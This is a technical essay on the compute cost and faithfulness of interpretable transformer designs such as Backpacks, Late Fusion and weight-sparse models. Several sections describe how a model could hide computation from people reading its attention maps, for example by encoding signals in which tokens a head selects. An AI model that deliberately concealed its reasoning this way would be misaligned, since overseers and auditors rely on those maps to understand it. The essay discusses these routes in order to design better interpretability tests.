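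The formula may also be wrong. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports that it fits the recovered data relatively poorly and favors more flexible statistical models. *Skaling* (2026) compares the formula with a newer law on several collections of training runs. At the furthest extrapolation on one full collection, the two were about equally accurate, with errors of 2.46 and 2.32. When the researchers fitted both to a sparser, L-shaped selection of the runs, the older formula's error was about six times as large. Fitting the formula is also delicate. The standard procedure, as *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes it, starts a separate search from each of 4,500 combinations of the five constants and keeps the best result. It is therefore reasonable to give an estimate such as "about four times the compute", but not to add a decimal place.

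The conversion does not work for the Late Fusion models. The ordinary transformer's loss on children's stories was 1.8114 nats, below the 2024 estimate of the unavoidable loss, 1.8172, so its reducible loss would be negative. This can happen because simple stories are more predictable than web pages and a different vocabulary changes the loss per token. The constants therefore have to come from the same kind of text as the model.

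Nobody has published a comparable fit for these stories. If their unavoidable loss were 1.0 nats, Late Fusion's gap would correspond to a factor of 1.9, and if it were 1.5 nats, a factor of 4.4. Both figures also use the exponent from web text and assume a sensible balance of model size and data, which may not hold for a model trained for two passes over a small dataset.

The other designs have slightly lower multipliers. If the web-text minimum applied to OLMo's test passages, its loss of 2.24 nats would leave R at about 0.42, and the sparse version's gap would correspond to a multiplier of about 1.8. The Backpack's multiplier can be estimated without a scaling law because it reached about the same loss as the 124M transformer after the same number of tokens. Its passes took 1.4 times as long, so its multiplier is about 1.4 if the extra time in training is similar.

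### What makes the tax look too large or too small

The studies have several biases, which don't all point the same way. The effect of unequal size is the easiest to estimate. Late Fusion's smaller size alone would account for 0.088 nats of its 0.095-nat gap under the web-text constants. That figure can't be taken literally, for the reasons above, but the experiment doesn't rule out that size explains most of the gap.

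The Backpack has the opposite problem, and the scaling law is more reliable here because the models and dataset fall within the range of the original fit. Increasing an ordinary transformer from 124M to 170M parameters at 52 billion tokens should lower its loss by about 0.08 nats. A 170M-parameter Backpack that only matches the smaller transformer is therefore about 0.08 nats worse than an ordinary transformer of its own size, or about 8% worse in perplexity. This estimate ignores that Hewitt and colleagues trained on the same text about five times, which is less useful than training on the same amount of new text.

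The tax probably looks larger than it is because new designs usually inherit learning rates, schedules and initial values that researchers spent years tuning for ordinary transformers. Hewitt and colleagues trained Backpacks and ordinary transformers for 100,000 steps each, even though Backpacks took longer to converge. Kerce and Fox describe one learning rate for all their Dual-Stream models, regardless of the type of mixing.

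Oskin's results indicate how much tuning can matter. With every head bounded, LAMBADA perplexity was 146.2 under both the sparsity and the crispness penalty, but 209.6 under the crispness penalty alone. The difference is 0.36 nats on the target word, which is more than the 0.29 nats between the better version and the ordinary model. Testing only the worse setting would have more than doubled the apparent tax.

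But trying many settings creates a bias in the other direction if the baseline is run only once. Oskin compared 15 combinations of bounded heads and penalties with a single ordinary run. One combination had a perplexity of 94.4, better than the ordinary model's 109.4, but a lucky result is likely with that many attempts. Oskin therefore does not rank the settings by small differences and calls for repeated runs.

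Researchers underestimate the gap between the models if they treat a gap too small to detect in single runs as zero. Single runs alone don't bias the measured gap, since luck can favour either model.

Short training can also hide a tax. On LAMBADA, Oskin's two models with readable attention and feed-forward layers trailed the ordinary model by 0.06 and 0.005 nats after one pass over the data, and by 0.23 and 0.19 after a second. Oskin still describes this as parity, because the other scores changed less and LAMBADA perplexity varies a lot between runs. That could be right, but both models fell further behind, and a restriction may well matter more once a model has learned the easy patterns.

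Other features of these studies probably make the tax look smaller than it is. The Late Fusion and Dual-Stream models learned from easy text, and the Dual-Stream baseline already had two streams. Average loss can hide a large drop in an ability that only a few tokens depend on, as it did for question answering in He and colleagues' models.

The corrections seem more likely to raise the Backpack and Dual-Stream figures than to lower them. The Late Fusion figure could move either way, because the difference in size could account for nearly the whole gap, but the simplicity of the stories could also make the gap look smaller than it is.

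### How to measure the tax properly

A fair test would compare loss at equal computation and at several sizes. Researchers could train an ordinary transformer and each readable design at, say, five compute budgets, from a 70M-parameter model on 1.4 billion tokens to a 1B-parameter model on 20 billion. All of them should use the same web text and vocabulary. The budget should count actual operations, so that a design whose layers need fewer operations can be wider and one whose layers need more has to be smaller.

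Each design would then have its own curve of loss against computation. The horizontal distance between two curves is the compute multiplier, so it can be measured without borrowed constants. The researchers should also report parameters, memory and speed, since a design can do well on one of these and badly on another.

The experiment needs models of several sizes to show whether the gap is constant or proportional to R. With the 2024 constants, R falls from about 1.84 to 0.71 over this range. A gap of 0.05 nats in the smallest models would stay at 0.05 in the largest if constant, but shrink to about 0.02 if proportional, so the experiment has to detect a difference of about 0.03 nats.

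That determines how many runs are needed. The five successful models in Oskin's comparison of ordinary runs differed by up to 0.03 nats on held-out text, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.015. With five runs of each design, the uncertainty in the difference between the two averages would be about 0.01 nats, which is barely enough. The count should include failed runs, because an average of only the successful ones would hide it if a readable design failed more often.

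Each design, including the ordinary transformer, should be tuned separately, with the same number of trials to find its learning rate, initial values and any penalties. The researchers would do this at the smaller sizes, fix the settings and then start the runs to be compared, with new random seeds. This prevents the readable designs from inheriting unsuitable settings and rules out comparing the best of 15 variants with a single baseline.

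Restricted versions should differ from the baseline by one change at a time. For the Dual-Stream Transformer, this means training all four combinations of stream count (one or two) and mixing type (dense or Kronecker) on the same data. Sparse post-training should be compared with a control that receives the same amount of additional ordinary training, and Transformer Programs should be tested after extraction.

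The tests should also include questions about a passage, running calculations and long texts, because a design could get worse at these without a visible change in its average loss.

None of this would require a frontier laboratory. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the largest run would need 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. One Nvidia H100 working at 40% of its peak speed could finish that run in about three and a half days, a quarter of the time that Draye and colleagues spent fine-tuning OLMo on the same kind of processor.

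## What the designs make faithful and what stays hidden

Whether a design is worth its cost depends on how much more faithful it makes the attention map. A map shows influence between words if the content at each position belongs to the word there, the head moves it in a known way, and one can compute its effect on the output. The table shows how far each design meets these conditions and whether it also explains why a head attends where it does:

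| Design | Content belongs to the word | Known movement | Computable effect on output | Explains the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack, final step | Exactly | Exactly | Exactly, for scores | No |
| Transformer Programs | No, but variable names reveal the origin | Exactly | Exactly, by running the code | Yes |
| Late Fusion | Exactly | Exactly | Direct part only | No |
| Dual-Stream, default setting | No, but one can compute each word's share | Exactly, for fixed normalisation | Direct part only | No |
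| Bounded values | No | Partly | Direct part only | No |
| Sparse post-training | No | As in an ordinary transformer | Direct part only | Only with further tools |

"Direct part only" also describes an ordinary transformer, where one can compute what a head adds directly to the final scores but not how later feed-forward layers process its output. Transformer Programs are the only one of the six designs that explains the attention weights themselves, and the only one without a language-model version.

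### Guaranteed and measured faithfulness

A Backpack computes its scores by adding up contributions, so no experiment could show that the contributions add up to anything else. Similarly, an extracted Transformer Program matches the discrete network it came from by construction.

An ordinary transformer's final scores are also a sum, so adding up exactly is not enough to make a model readable. Oskin split up an ordinary model's score for "worst" after "It was the best of times, it was the". One feed-forward unit raised the scores of superlatives and another raised those of words such as "hell" and "dead", while the attention heads raised those of unrelated tokens. The network computes each of these terms as a vector from the whole text, whereas each term in a Backpack is a fixed vector that belongs to one word.

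Even a Backpack's contributions answer a narrower question than most readers have in mind. In the toy Backpack that read "river bank", "river" contributed 2.3 of the 2.5-point lead of "erosion" over "loan". But deleting "river" from the text does not lower the lead by 2.3. The weights for each sense must add up to 1, so "bank" now gets all of them:

| | Score for "erosion" | Score for "loan" | Lead of "erosion" |
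|---|---|---|---|
| Both words present | 2.8 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Contribution of "river" subtracted, weights unchanged | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| "River" deleted from the text | 2.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 |

Deleting the word changes the lead by 4.5, almost twice the word's contribution. Both numbers are correct, but only the deletion shows what the model would have predicted without the word. The deletion requires running the opaque weighting network again.

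Several studies changed a model or its input and watched the output. Hewitt and colleagues removed a gendered sense vector and measured pronoun probabilities. Chen and Kim swapped weights between sentences and so discovered the role of "the". Lee and colleagues ran extracted programs on every short input. Sparse post-training has the most systematic tests. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, another version of their paper, that nine heads preserved 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer when it had to copy a string of letters, whereas the ordinary GPT-2 needed 61 heads.

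The evidence for the other designs is weaker. In their main Late Fusion intervention, Kerce and Fox scored attention weights instead of predictions. For the Dual-Stream Transformer, they measured the loss after removing a whole stream, and Kerce later removed individual heads. Oskin disabled feed-forward units but did not edit attention channels.

None of these studies checked whether words with larger attention weights have larger effects on the prediction. Kerce and Fox still suggest that Late Fusion could give regulators reasoning traces to audit, such as a statement that the model attended to a word because one head tracked recency and another marked the word as appropriate. Without that check, nobody can tell whether such a statement describes the cause of the answer.

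### How to compare weights with effects

The test needs a readable model, an ordinary one with the same training budget, and a few thousand passages in which the next word depends on particular earlier words. For each passage, researchers would:

1. Record how much attention each head gives each word.
2. Subtract what one head fetched from one word, leave all its other weights as they were, run the remaining layers, and record the change in the log-probability of the correct next word.
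3. Restore the head, replace the word itself with a plausible alternative, and record the change again.
4. Calculate how well the weights predict the changes in each model.

Step 2 tests whether an attention weight measures the effect of the content the head moved. Step 3 measures the word's effect through every route, including its influence on where heads attend. If a word has a large effect in step 3 but little weight anywhere in the map, it must act through routes the map doesn't show. If the weights predict the effects no better in the readable model than in the ordinary one, the design has not made its map more faithful.

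Subtracting content can put a model in a state that never occurred in training, so researchers should also try substituting content from another passage. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, used substitution on ordinary ten-layer transformers that extract digits. Each model takes a number, a base and a digit position, and outputs the digit at that position. For 255 in base 16, the digit at position 0 is 15.

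At the place in the prompt where the digit position appears, a linear readout could recover a quotient that depends on all three inputs (R² = 0.96). Darade and Thorat tested whether the output positions fetched this quotient by replacing the keys and values that those positions read from there with those from a different problem. When the other problem differed only in its number or only in its base, the answer never changed. When it differed only in its digit position, the model gave the other problem's answer 99.84% of the time.

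In this case, a simple reading of the attention map would have been right even though the vector contained mixed information. A head may fetch only part of what a vector contains, so mixing can make the map misleading but doesn't always do so. This evidence comes from a single task with small networks.

For these designs, researchers should replace keys and values separately, which Darade and Thorat did not do. In Late Fusion, each value contains only the token's own embedding. If replacing only the keys with those from another context changes the answer, context must have acted by changing which tokens received attention.

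### How hard computation can move elsewhere

The central objection to all these designs is that if a design rules out context-dependent computation in the part people read, training may put it in a part they don't. Predicting text requires a lot of this computation.

An older method, continuous bag-of-words, predicts a missing word from the plain average of the vectors of the words around it. Hewitt and colleagues point out that it is technically a Backpack with one sense per word and equal weights. Nothing in it is hidden, but it cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Hewitt and colleagues expected that a language model would need context-dependent weights to be expressive enough, so they used a transformer to compute the weights.

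*Backpack Language Models* also notes that a sufficiently complex weighting network could treat the sense vectors as an arbitrary basis if enough of them are independent. A 100-word passage supplies 1,600 sense vectors, more than twice the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2's stream. In the extreme case, the network would work out its answer internally and then choose whatever weights produced it. The contributions would still add up exactly, but they would only be coordinates of that answer. The use of "the" to signal a singular or plural subject is a mild case. The requirement that weights be positive limits the problem, and the specialised senses and successful edits suggest that trained Backpacks are far from the extreme.

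Late Fusion can hide information in a similar way, because context can still affect which token a head selects, as in the running-total example. Suppose the text so far is "The film was not, in the end, very". At the first comma, an early layer could record in the context stream that the clause is negative. A head at "very" could then attend to that comma if the clause is negative and to "The" if it isn't. The head would fetch only the embedding of a comma or of "The", but a later feed-forward layer could learn to treat the comma as a sign of negation. The attention map would show attention to the comma and none to "not".

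Freezing the values narrows the hidden channel but doesn't close it, because heads can still convey information through their choice of tokens. A head that chooses one of 512 different tokens can convey log₂ 512 = 9 bits, so Late Fusion's 36 heads could deliver up to 324 bits to each position through these choices alone, and more if they split their attention in graded proportions. Real text repeats many tokens, which lowers the limit.

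In their Dual-Stream paper, Kerce and Fox acknowledge that more analysis is needed to explain why heads select particular tokens and what feed-forward layers do with them. The design's readable tables show the weights between heads. In the deepest layers, these weights reach about 3.5, and one head collects content from many others and passes it on. A reader can see from the table which heads exchange content, but not what that content is.

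### Evidence that this happens

Feed-forward layers are the clearest precedent. According to Elhage and colleagues, they typically have four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so many signals must share the same space. Networks appear to manage this through superposition, representing several features with overlapping sets of neurons or directions.

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic tried to discourage superposition with softmax linear units, which multiply each neuron's input by its softmax share:

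SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

One strong input survives almost intact, while several moderate inputs suppress one another. This made more neurons look interpretable but hurt performance, so the researchers added a layer normalisation step, which subtracts the average and rescales the result to a standard size. Four neurons are enough to show the side effect:

| Pattern | Input | After SoLU | After normalisation |
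|---|---|---|---|
| One strong neuron | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.8, 0, 0, 0 | 1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 |
| Two moderate neurons | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.37, 0.37, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

After SoLU, the pattern shared across neurons is about seven times shorter than the single-neuron one, but normalisation gives both the same length. A network can therefore keep information in weak, shared patterns that normalisation then amplifies. *Softmax Linear Units* concludes that SoLU may have made some features clearer by hiding others more deeply.

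Oskin's bounded-value models offer more direct but mixed evidence. In the failed run with nine bounded heads and three ordinary ones, work apparently moved into the ordinary heads, which are unreadable. In the models that trained successfully, some of the work of early attention may have moved into the readable feed-forward layer instead. About three quarters of the readable model's score for "worst" came from attention heads and named units, and the rest from ordinary feed-forward units.

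Wen and colleagues show theoretically that many attention patterns can give equally good predictions, and they argue that this also holds for larger transformers. Extra layers can pass their input along unchanged, so a deeper model can use any solution a small one can. Reading one component in isolation is therefore unreliable at any size. The argument doesn't predict which of the possible solutions training will find.

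Self-repair, the compensation that McGrath and colleagues found when they replaced an attention layer's output, gives the objection weaker support because it happens in a finished model during a single prediction, while the objection is about where training puts a computation. Still, it shows that functions in language models aren't tied to single components. It also complicates the causal test, so researchers should remove groups of heads as well as single ones, and measure the compensation in both the readable model and a matched ordinary one. No published study appears to have measured self-repair in such a pair.

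### What it takes to explain a readable map

Even a faithful map leaves open why a head attended to one word and not another. Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) address this question in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. If the vectors at two positions are sums of features, the attention score between them splits into one term for every pair of features:

score = Σₐ Σ_b (query from feature a) · (key from feature b)

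With 50 active features at each position, a single head's attention score for one pair of positions has 2,500 terms to examine. The attention weight also depends on the scores of all the competing positions. The usual graphs of influence between features hold the attention weights fixed, so they omit how those weights are computed.

Draye and colleagues did a related analysis of the sentence about the opposite of "large". In the sparse GPT-2, five attention links carried 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the answer, while the same share involved more than 40 heads in the ordinary model. The five queries depended mainly on features for quoted text at the final position. Draye and colleagues report that their results agree with those of Kamath and colleagues for the same kind of sentence.

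Across ten such graphs, explaining 90% of an influence took 16.1 times fewer links and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. Analysing a graph took minutes instead of hours. But explaining even these simplified graphs required a separately trained transcoder, and training one for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo was too expensive for the researchers. A person also has to work out what each feature means.

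### Why a known interface might still help

Supporters of readable designs can accept all this and still argue that moving the opaque computation is useful if the part that stays hidden is smaller or has known effects on the rest of the model.

The hidden part of a Backpack, its weighting network, is as large as an ordinary transformer that predicts equally well, but each weight has a known effect. In the toy model, setting sense 1 of "bank" to zero lowers the score for "loan" after "river bank" by exactly 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The edit leaves the weights unchanged because the network computes them from embeddings, not from sense vectors. Since no weight can be negative, the edit can never raise the score for "loan" in any text, and the opaque network determines only the size of the effect.

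An ordinary transformer offers no such guarantee. The guarantee seems to have practical value, since sense-vector edits worked better than training all the parameters when side effects had to stay very small. But the edits had more side effects under looser limits, so knowing how an edit changes a score doesn't ensure that the change is wanted everywhere the word occurs.

Most of the evidence that the remaining computation becomes easier to analyse comes from sparse post-training, which produced smaller circuits and faster tracing. Wen and colleagues' toy models add some support, since attention patterns varied less in one set-up that supplied a clean code from the first layer. Late Fusion has no comparable evidence, and Kerce and Fox did not analyse what its feed-forward layers add to the context stream. Researchers could test Late Fusion by analysing it and an ordinary model with the same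 tools and time, and comparing how well the resulting explanations predict the effects of new interventions.

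## Whether such designs could compete at frontier scale

Nobody has trained any of these designs near frontier scale. The main tests of designs that change what attention carries used models with 13 million to 170 million parameters. Some adapted Backpacks and a model with codebooks were several times larger, but had under a billion. Sparse post-training has worked on a model with 7 billion parameters, though it limits the number of attention links rather than what they carry.

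The gap in computation is much wider. The largest of the original Backpacks took about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, assuming six operations per parameter per token. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computation in AI, estimates that the largest training runs of 2025 used more than 10²⁶, or about two million times as many. Extrapolating the tax that far from a few small models would be unreliable. Several larger or more ambitious models that are readable in other ways offer some indirect evidence.

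### An 8-billion-parameter model with a concept layer

The most direct claim that interpretability stays cheap at scale comes from a company describing its own product. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* presents Steerling-8B, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens in blocks instead of always predicting the next one. Between the transformer and the output scores sits a concept layer, which rebuilds the transformer's final vector as

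h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is a weighted sum of vectors for about 33,000 labelled concepts, û is a similar sum over three times as many concepts that the model learns on its own, and ε is the remainder. The scores are linear in h̄, so each concept's contribution to a word's score can be calculated exactly.

Steerling-8B's design resembles a Backpack with concepts in place of word senses. An ordinary transformer computes the concept weights, with no added restrictions on how its attention mixes words. The model is therefore evidence about the interpretability tax of a readable last step, but provides almost no evidence about the tax of restricting attention.

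In Guide Labs' earlier account, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) called interpretability a "fixed tax". They trained models at three sizes, with and without the concept layer, and plotted loss against computation on logarithmic axes. The two lines were nearly parallel. Parallel lines on such axes mean that the percentage gap in loss is constant, so the extra computation needed to close it is a constant multiple. With the exponent of 0.06 that the company later fitted for ordinary models, offsetting each extra 1% of loss takes about 18% more computation at any size.

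The later study fitted scaling laws to more models:

| Type of model | Loss exponent | Estimated minimum loss |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction, ordinary | −0.060 | 1.857 |
| Next-token prediction, with concepts | −0.070 | 1.193 |
| Diffusion, ordinary | −0.053 | 2.658 |
| Diffusion, with concepts | −0.072 | 1.942 |

Guide Labs concludes that the concept layer causes a small, fixed offset, but the lines for models with and without the layer aren't parallel. Taken literally, the lines imply that the models with concepts improve faster and would eventually overtake the ordinary ones. They also imply that the models with concepts have a much lower minimum loss on the same text, which is implausible because a concept layer cannot make text more predictable than it is.

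Guide Labs sensibly attributes the steeper slope to the fixed size of the concept library. The library takes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10M model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. The smallest models with concepts therefore perform unusually badly, and part of the improvement with size comes from this handicap shrinking. This explanation means the fits don't show how large the gap will be once the handicap is gone.

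The comparison also covers a narrower range than the company's description of "three orders of magnitude" of computation suggests. The ordinary models in the sweep used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations, and those with concepts used between 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10²⁰, so the two overlap over only about a factor of ten. The rest of the range comes from Steerling-8B, which has no ordinary counterpart.

Guide Labs used the small models to predict Steerling-8B's loss. The prediction of 2.61 nats was fairly close to the actual 2.72, but the error of 0.11 nats is larger than the whole measured gap between Late Fusion and an ordinary transformer. On benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This is a respectable result, but those models also differ in their data and in how they generate text.

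Guide Labs' decision to keep the remainder ε in Steerling-8B is more informative than the curves. In the 2025 version, every prediction had to pass through the concepts. Guide Labs tested a version of Steerling-8B without the remainder, but it lost so much capability that the company kept the remainder. About 88% of the final model's score magnitude comes through the concept layer, including the unlabelled concepts.

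### Weight-sparse transformers

The weight-sparse transformers that Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained on Python code have the highest reported tax. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to trace.

On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same loss. The circuit that closes a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and nine connections. But these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers write that these models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

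Much of the problem is that graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion such operations per second in 16-bit precision, but its general-purpose circuits, which can skip scattered zeros, manage about 60 trillion. A chip built for sparse weights would still need extra wiring to send each nonzero weight to the right place. Training also requires dense calculations to work out which weights should stay nonzero.

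Later work has added more evidence for these models' readability than for their efficiency. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The OpenAI researchers hope to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and study them to learn what to look for in ordinary frontier models.

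None of this applies directly to designs with frozen or bounded values, which keep the weight matrices dense and suit existing chips. But it shows that an interpretability tax can be large enough to prevent a design from competing at all.

### Two replacements for attention

In *Prototype Transformer*, Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) replace attention maps with a mechanism they consider easier to read. Each layer has 32 learned vectors, called prototypes, each with its own communication channel. A position writes to a channel in proportion to how well it matches the prototype. The channel keeps a running average in which older material fades, and later positions read from it according to a similar match. Some prototypes came to represent nameable concepts, such as "woman". However, positions still write from the mixed residual stream, so the problem of mixing remains.

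In the larger of two comparisons, the Prototype Transformer had a perplexity of 29.5, against 25.8 for an ordinary transformer in the style of Meta's Llama models. Judging by their published dimensions, these models have only about 45 million parameters. The perplexity gap was 15.0% in the small comparison and 14.3% in the larger one. Yordanov and colleagues reasonably describe it as holding steady or slightly improving. The difference in loss fell only from 0.140 to 0.134 nats, while the ordinary model's loss fell from 4.37 to 3.25.

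The Prototype Transformer had more trouble with longer texts. When the researchers extended the small models' context from 256 to 2,048 tokens, the ordinary transformer's perplexity fell from 78.7 to 61.9, but the Prototype Transformer's was still 83.0 at the longest setting. All its information about earlier text has to fit through its channels. Doubling the model's width lowered its perplexity to 70.2. In exchange, the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the length of the text, whereas ordinary attention needs computation that grows with the square of the length.

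*Memory Mosaics at scale* (Zhang and Bottou, 2025) provides the best evidence that a redesigned attention layer can compete with ordinary attention in a large model. The redesigned layers store pairs of keys and values, as ordinary attention does, but each key summarises the recent past and its value includes the token that came next. A single layer can therefore continue a repeated phrase, whereas an ordinary transformer needs two. The model keeps separate memories for nearby and distant text.

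A redesigned 9.9B-parameter model and an 8.8B-parameter transformer, each trained on a trillion tokens, both averaged 52.2 on 19 benchmarks, but the redesigned model used about 13% more computation per token. On questions about one of several unrelated documents in 32,000 tokens of text, the redesigned model scored 53.4 and the transformer scored 41.1. Removing the redesigned model's long-distance memory after training hardly changed its results on 13 of the benchmarks, so at least one component has a fairly distinct function.

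But Memory Mosaics is "transparent" mainly in that its mathematics is simple. Its values come from mixed vectors, and Zhang and Bottou did not test whether its attention shows which words mattered. The result shows that an alternative to ordinary attention can work at 10 billion parameters, but not that a readable one would.

### Reasons the tax might grow

The strongest reason to expect the tax to grow is that simple tasks seldom require one position to use what another has worked out, while harder tasks require it more often. In the three circuits that the OpenAI researchers analysed by hand, the information the heads carry depends largely on single tokens. In the circuit that tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, for instance, one head copies the variable's name to the position of "set()", and a later head uses the name to find that position and fetch "set()". Late Fusion should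 be able to do this, because only the key needs context.

Following a chain of assignments takes more sequential lookups in Late Fusion than in an ordinary transformer. Suppose a program sets each variable equal to the previous one, and the model has to find the variable eight steps back. In an ordinary transformer, every position can look up what an earlier position has already found, so its reach doubles with each round and gets to eight steps in three rounds. In Late Fusion, each lookup returns only the name written at that position, which is one step further back. Starting from the last assignment, the model therefore needs seven lookups in a row. For 64 steps, it needs 63, while an ordinary transformer needs six. Signals hidden in the keys could help a little, but they would make the attention harder to read.

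If frontier tasks contain many such chains, the interpretability tax will be larger than experiments on small models trained on stories suggest. The drop in reading comprehension that He and colleagues measured is an early hint of this. In *Memory Attention*, Kang (2026) found a milder effect in a 24-layer model whose values came only from a learned table of tokens in each layer. Although the tables added 190 million parameters, WikiText perplexity rose from 31.84 to 32.94 and average accuracy fell by 0.8 points on seven tasks, none of which requires long calculations.

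Even if a gap stays constant in nats, closing it takes more compute as models improve. The Prototype Transformer's gap of 0.134 nats would correspond to a compute multiplier of about 2 for an ordinary model with a reducible loss of 1.0 nats, and about 30 at Chinchilla's reducible loss. These figures are only illustrative, because they use constants from different text and assume that the pattern in two small comparisons holds for large models. They still suggest that a constant percentage gap can mean a growing compute penalty.

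Large training runs can also go wrong in ways that small tests don't reveal. Late in Steerling-8B's main training run, the labelled and unlabelled concepts began to carry overlapping information, which Guide Labs had not seen in its smaller experiments. About a third of the less common concepts also never became active, however strongly the researchers steered the model toward them. Guide Labs had to add another training stage to address these problems.

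### Reasons it might shrink

Some of the overhead is fixed, so it makes up a smaller share of a larger model. Guide Labs expects its concept layer to take up less than 1% of the parameters in a frontier model, if the concept library stays the same size. The share taken up by vocabulary-sized tables also shrinks, because they grow in proportion to a model's width while most of its other matrices grow with the square of the width.

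Larger models also have more capacity to work around a restriction. When leogao and colleagues increased the total size of their sparse models but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, loss fell and the circuits got smaller. Wider embeddings could let a frozen token stream carry more information about each word, and more heads could fetch more words at once.

However, more heads also give a model more ways to signal through which tokens it attends to, as in the example of the comma that stands for a negation. A large Late Fusion model might close the gap with ordinary transformers partly by using its attention map as a code. Its loss would then improve as the map became less informative, so a falling interpretability tax is an improvement only if the map remains faithful.

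Methods will probably improve, and small details can matter a lot. Kang also tested values made by adding a token's table entry to its contextual key. Without rescaling the table entries to a standard size, perplexity was 32.60, worse than an ordinary model's 31.84. Rescaling lowered it to 29.82. Most readable designs have had one small team and one or two rounds of experiments, so similar fixes may remain undiscovered.

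Ordinary transformers also improve. When Kang added a recent technique called attention residuals to both models, the advantage of the new values fell from 6% to 3%. The advantage also shrank with scale. At a width of 1,024, the ordinary model needed 1.42 times as many training tokens to reach the same loss, but at 2,048 it needed only 1.16 times as many. Kang's new values contain context and aren't readable in the sense meant here, but a readable design could lose its early gains in the same way.

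The performance penalty from fully restricting every layer seems more likely to grow than shrink with scale, because the restriction removes a kind of computation that difficult tasks use. Partial restrictions are more promising, since using token-only values in the last third of layers has so far lowered the loss.

### Fitting into a modern training system

Frontier models depend on specialised software and hardware, and a design that doesn't work with them has a disadvantage that loss curves don't measure. Frozen and bounded values cause few problems of this kind because they change the inputs to attention but not the softmax. He et al. give code in which a layer looks up its values by token and passes them to a standard fast attention routine.

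Reading the attention map is harder. *Expected Attention* (2025) points out that fast routines compute attention scores on the fly and never store the full matrix. Anyone inspecting the weights therefore has to recompute them. A single head has about 8 billion weights for a text of 128,000 tokens, so an overseer would have to choose a few heads and positions to examine.

Many large models use mixture-of-experts layers, which replace each feed-forward layer with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. The equations of Late Fusion and bounded values allow this, but the choice of expert depends on context, so it adds another decision that the attention map doesn't explain. Yordanov and colleagues left such models out of their comparison, and Kang's tests of them are still in progress. The OpenAI researchers think experts might make weight-sparse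 models more efficient and easier to interpret.

While generating text, a model caches the keys and values of all earlier tokens. This cache grows with every token, and *BeaconKV* (2026) identifies it as a major memory bottleneck for long texts and reasoning. A frozen token stream could be an advantage here because its values depend only on which tokens appeared. The model can discard these values and rebuild them from the token identities.

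Take an ordinary model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a separate key and value for every head. At 16-bit precision, a text of 128,000 tokens needs

2 × 32 × 4,096 × 128,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 67 gigabytes

where the first 2 counts keys and values. Late Fusion would need only the keys, or about 34 gigabytes, plus half a megabyte for the token identities. Its values are the embeddings themselves, which the model already holds in memory.

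Designs with a separate table in each layer save less. He and colleagues calculate that theirs, which uses tables in a third of the layers, saves

(L/3) × d × (T − V)

stored numbers, where L is the number of layers, d the width, T the length of the text and V the size of the vocabulary. The saving is negative until the text has more tokens than the vocabulary, although the tables can sit in cheaper memory outside the graphics processor.

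No one appears to have measured the memory saving in a model whose token stream is frozen throughout. Kang analyses a related scheme that would halve the cache by rebuilding values from keys and tokens, but leaves it out of the speed tests. Those tests did cover moving the tables to ordinary computer memory, which took about as long per generated token as standard attention (17.2 milliseconds against 17.6). Rebuilding every past value at each step would move far more data, so it could slow the model down even while saving memory.

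Large models already shrink their caches in other ways, such as sharing keys and values between heads, but some of these methods don't suit frozen values. *Grouped Value Attention* (2026) describes a method that stores only values and reconstructs the keys from them. With token-only values, the reconstructed keys would also lack context, so heads could no longer use it to select which tokens to attend to.

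After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for solving problems, which it usually does by writing out long chains of reasoning. This might reduce the tax on frozen values. A Late Fusion model could follow the chain of assignments above by naming each variable as it goes, just as it could write out a running total. But it would have to generate more text, which already takes up much of the computation in this kind of training. Rewards might also strengthen hidden signals in the keys if those signals help solve problems. There are no published reinforcement learning results for any of the six main designs, and Guide Labs' paper describes only pretraining and a shorter second stage without reinforcement learning.

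### From a compute multiplier to months of delay

A multiplier is easier to judge as a delay. If a readable model needs *m* times as much computation as an ordinary one, it matches the ordinary model that developers could have built when they had 1/*m* of today's effective computation. With effective computation growing by a factor of *g* each year,

delay in months = 12 × ln(m) / ln(g)

Two estimates from 2024 give a rough value for *g*. Epoch AI found that the computation used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold each year. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a gain of about 2.8 times a year. Together they make *g* about 12. The last column shows the delay if spending on computation stopped growing and only algorithms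 improved:

| Case | Multiplier | Delay if both trends continue | Delay if only algorithms improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack, against a 124M transformer | 1.4 | 2 months | 4 months |
| Sparse OLMo-7B | 1.8 | 3 months | 7 months |
| Gap of 0.05 nats at Chinchilla's loss | 4.7 | 7 months | 18 months |
| Prototype Transformer's gap, if constant, at Chinchilla's loss | 30 | 16 months | 40 months |
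| Weight-sparse transformers | 100 to 1,000 | 22 to 33 months | 54 to 81 months |

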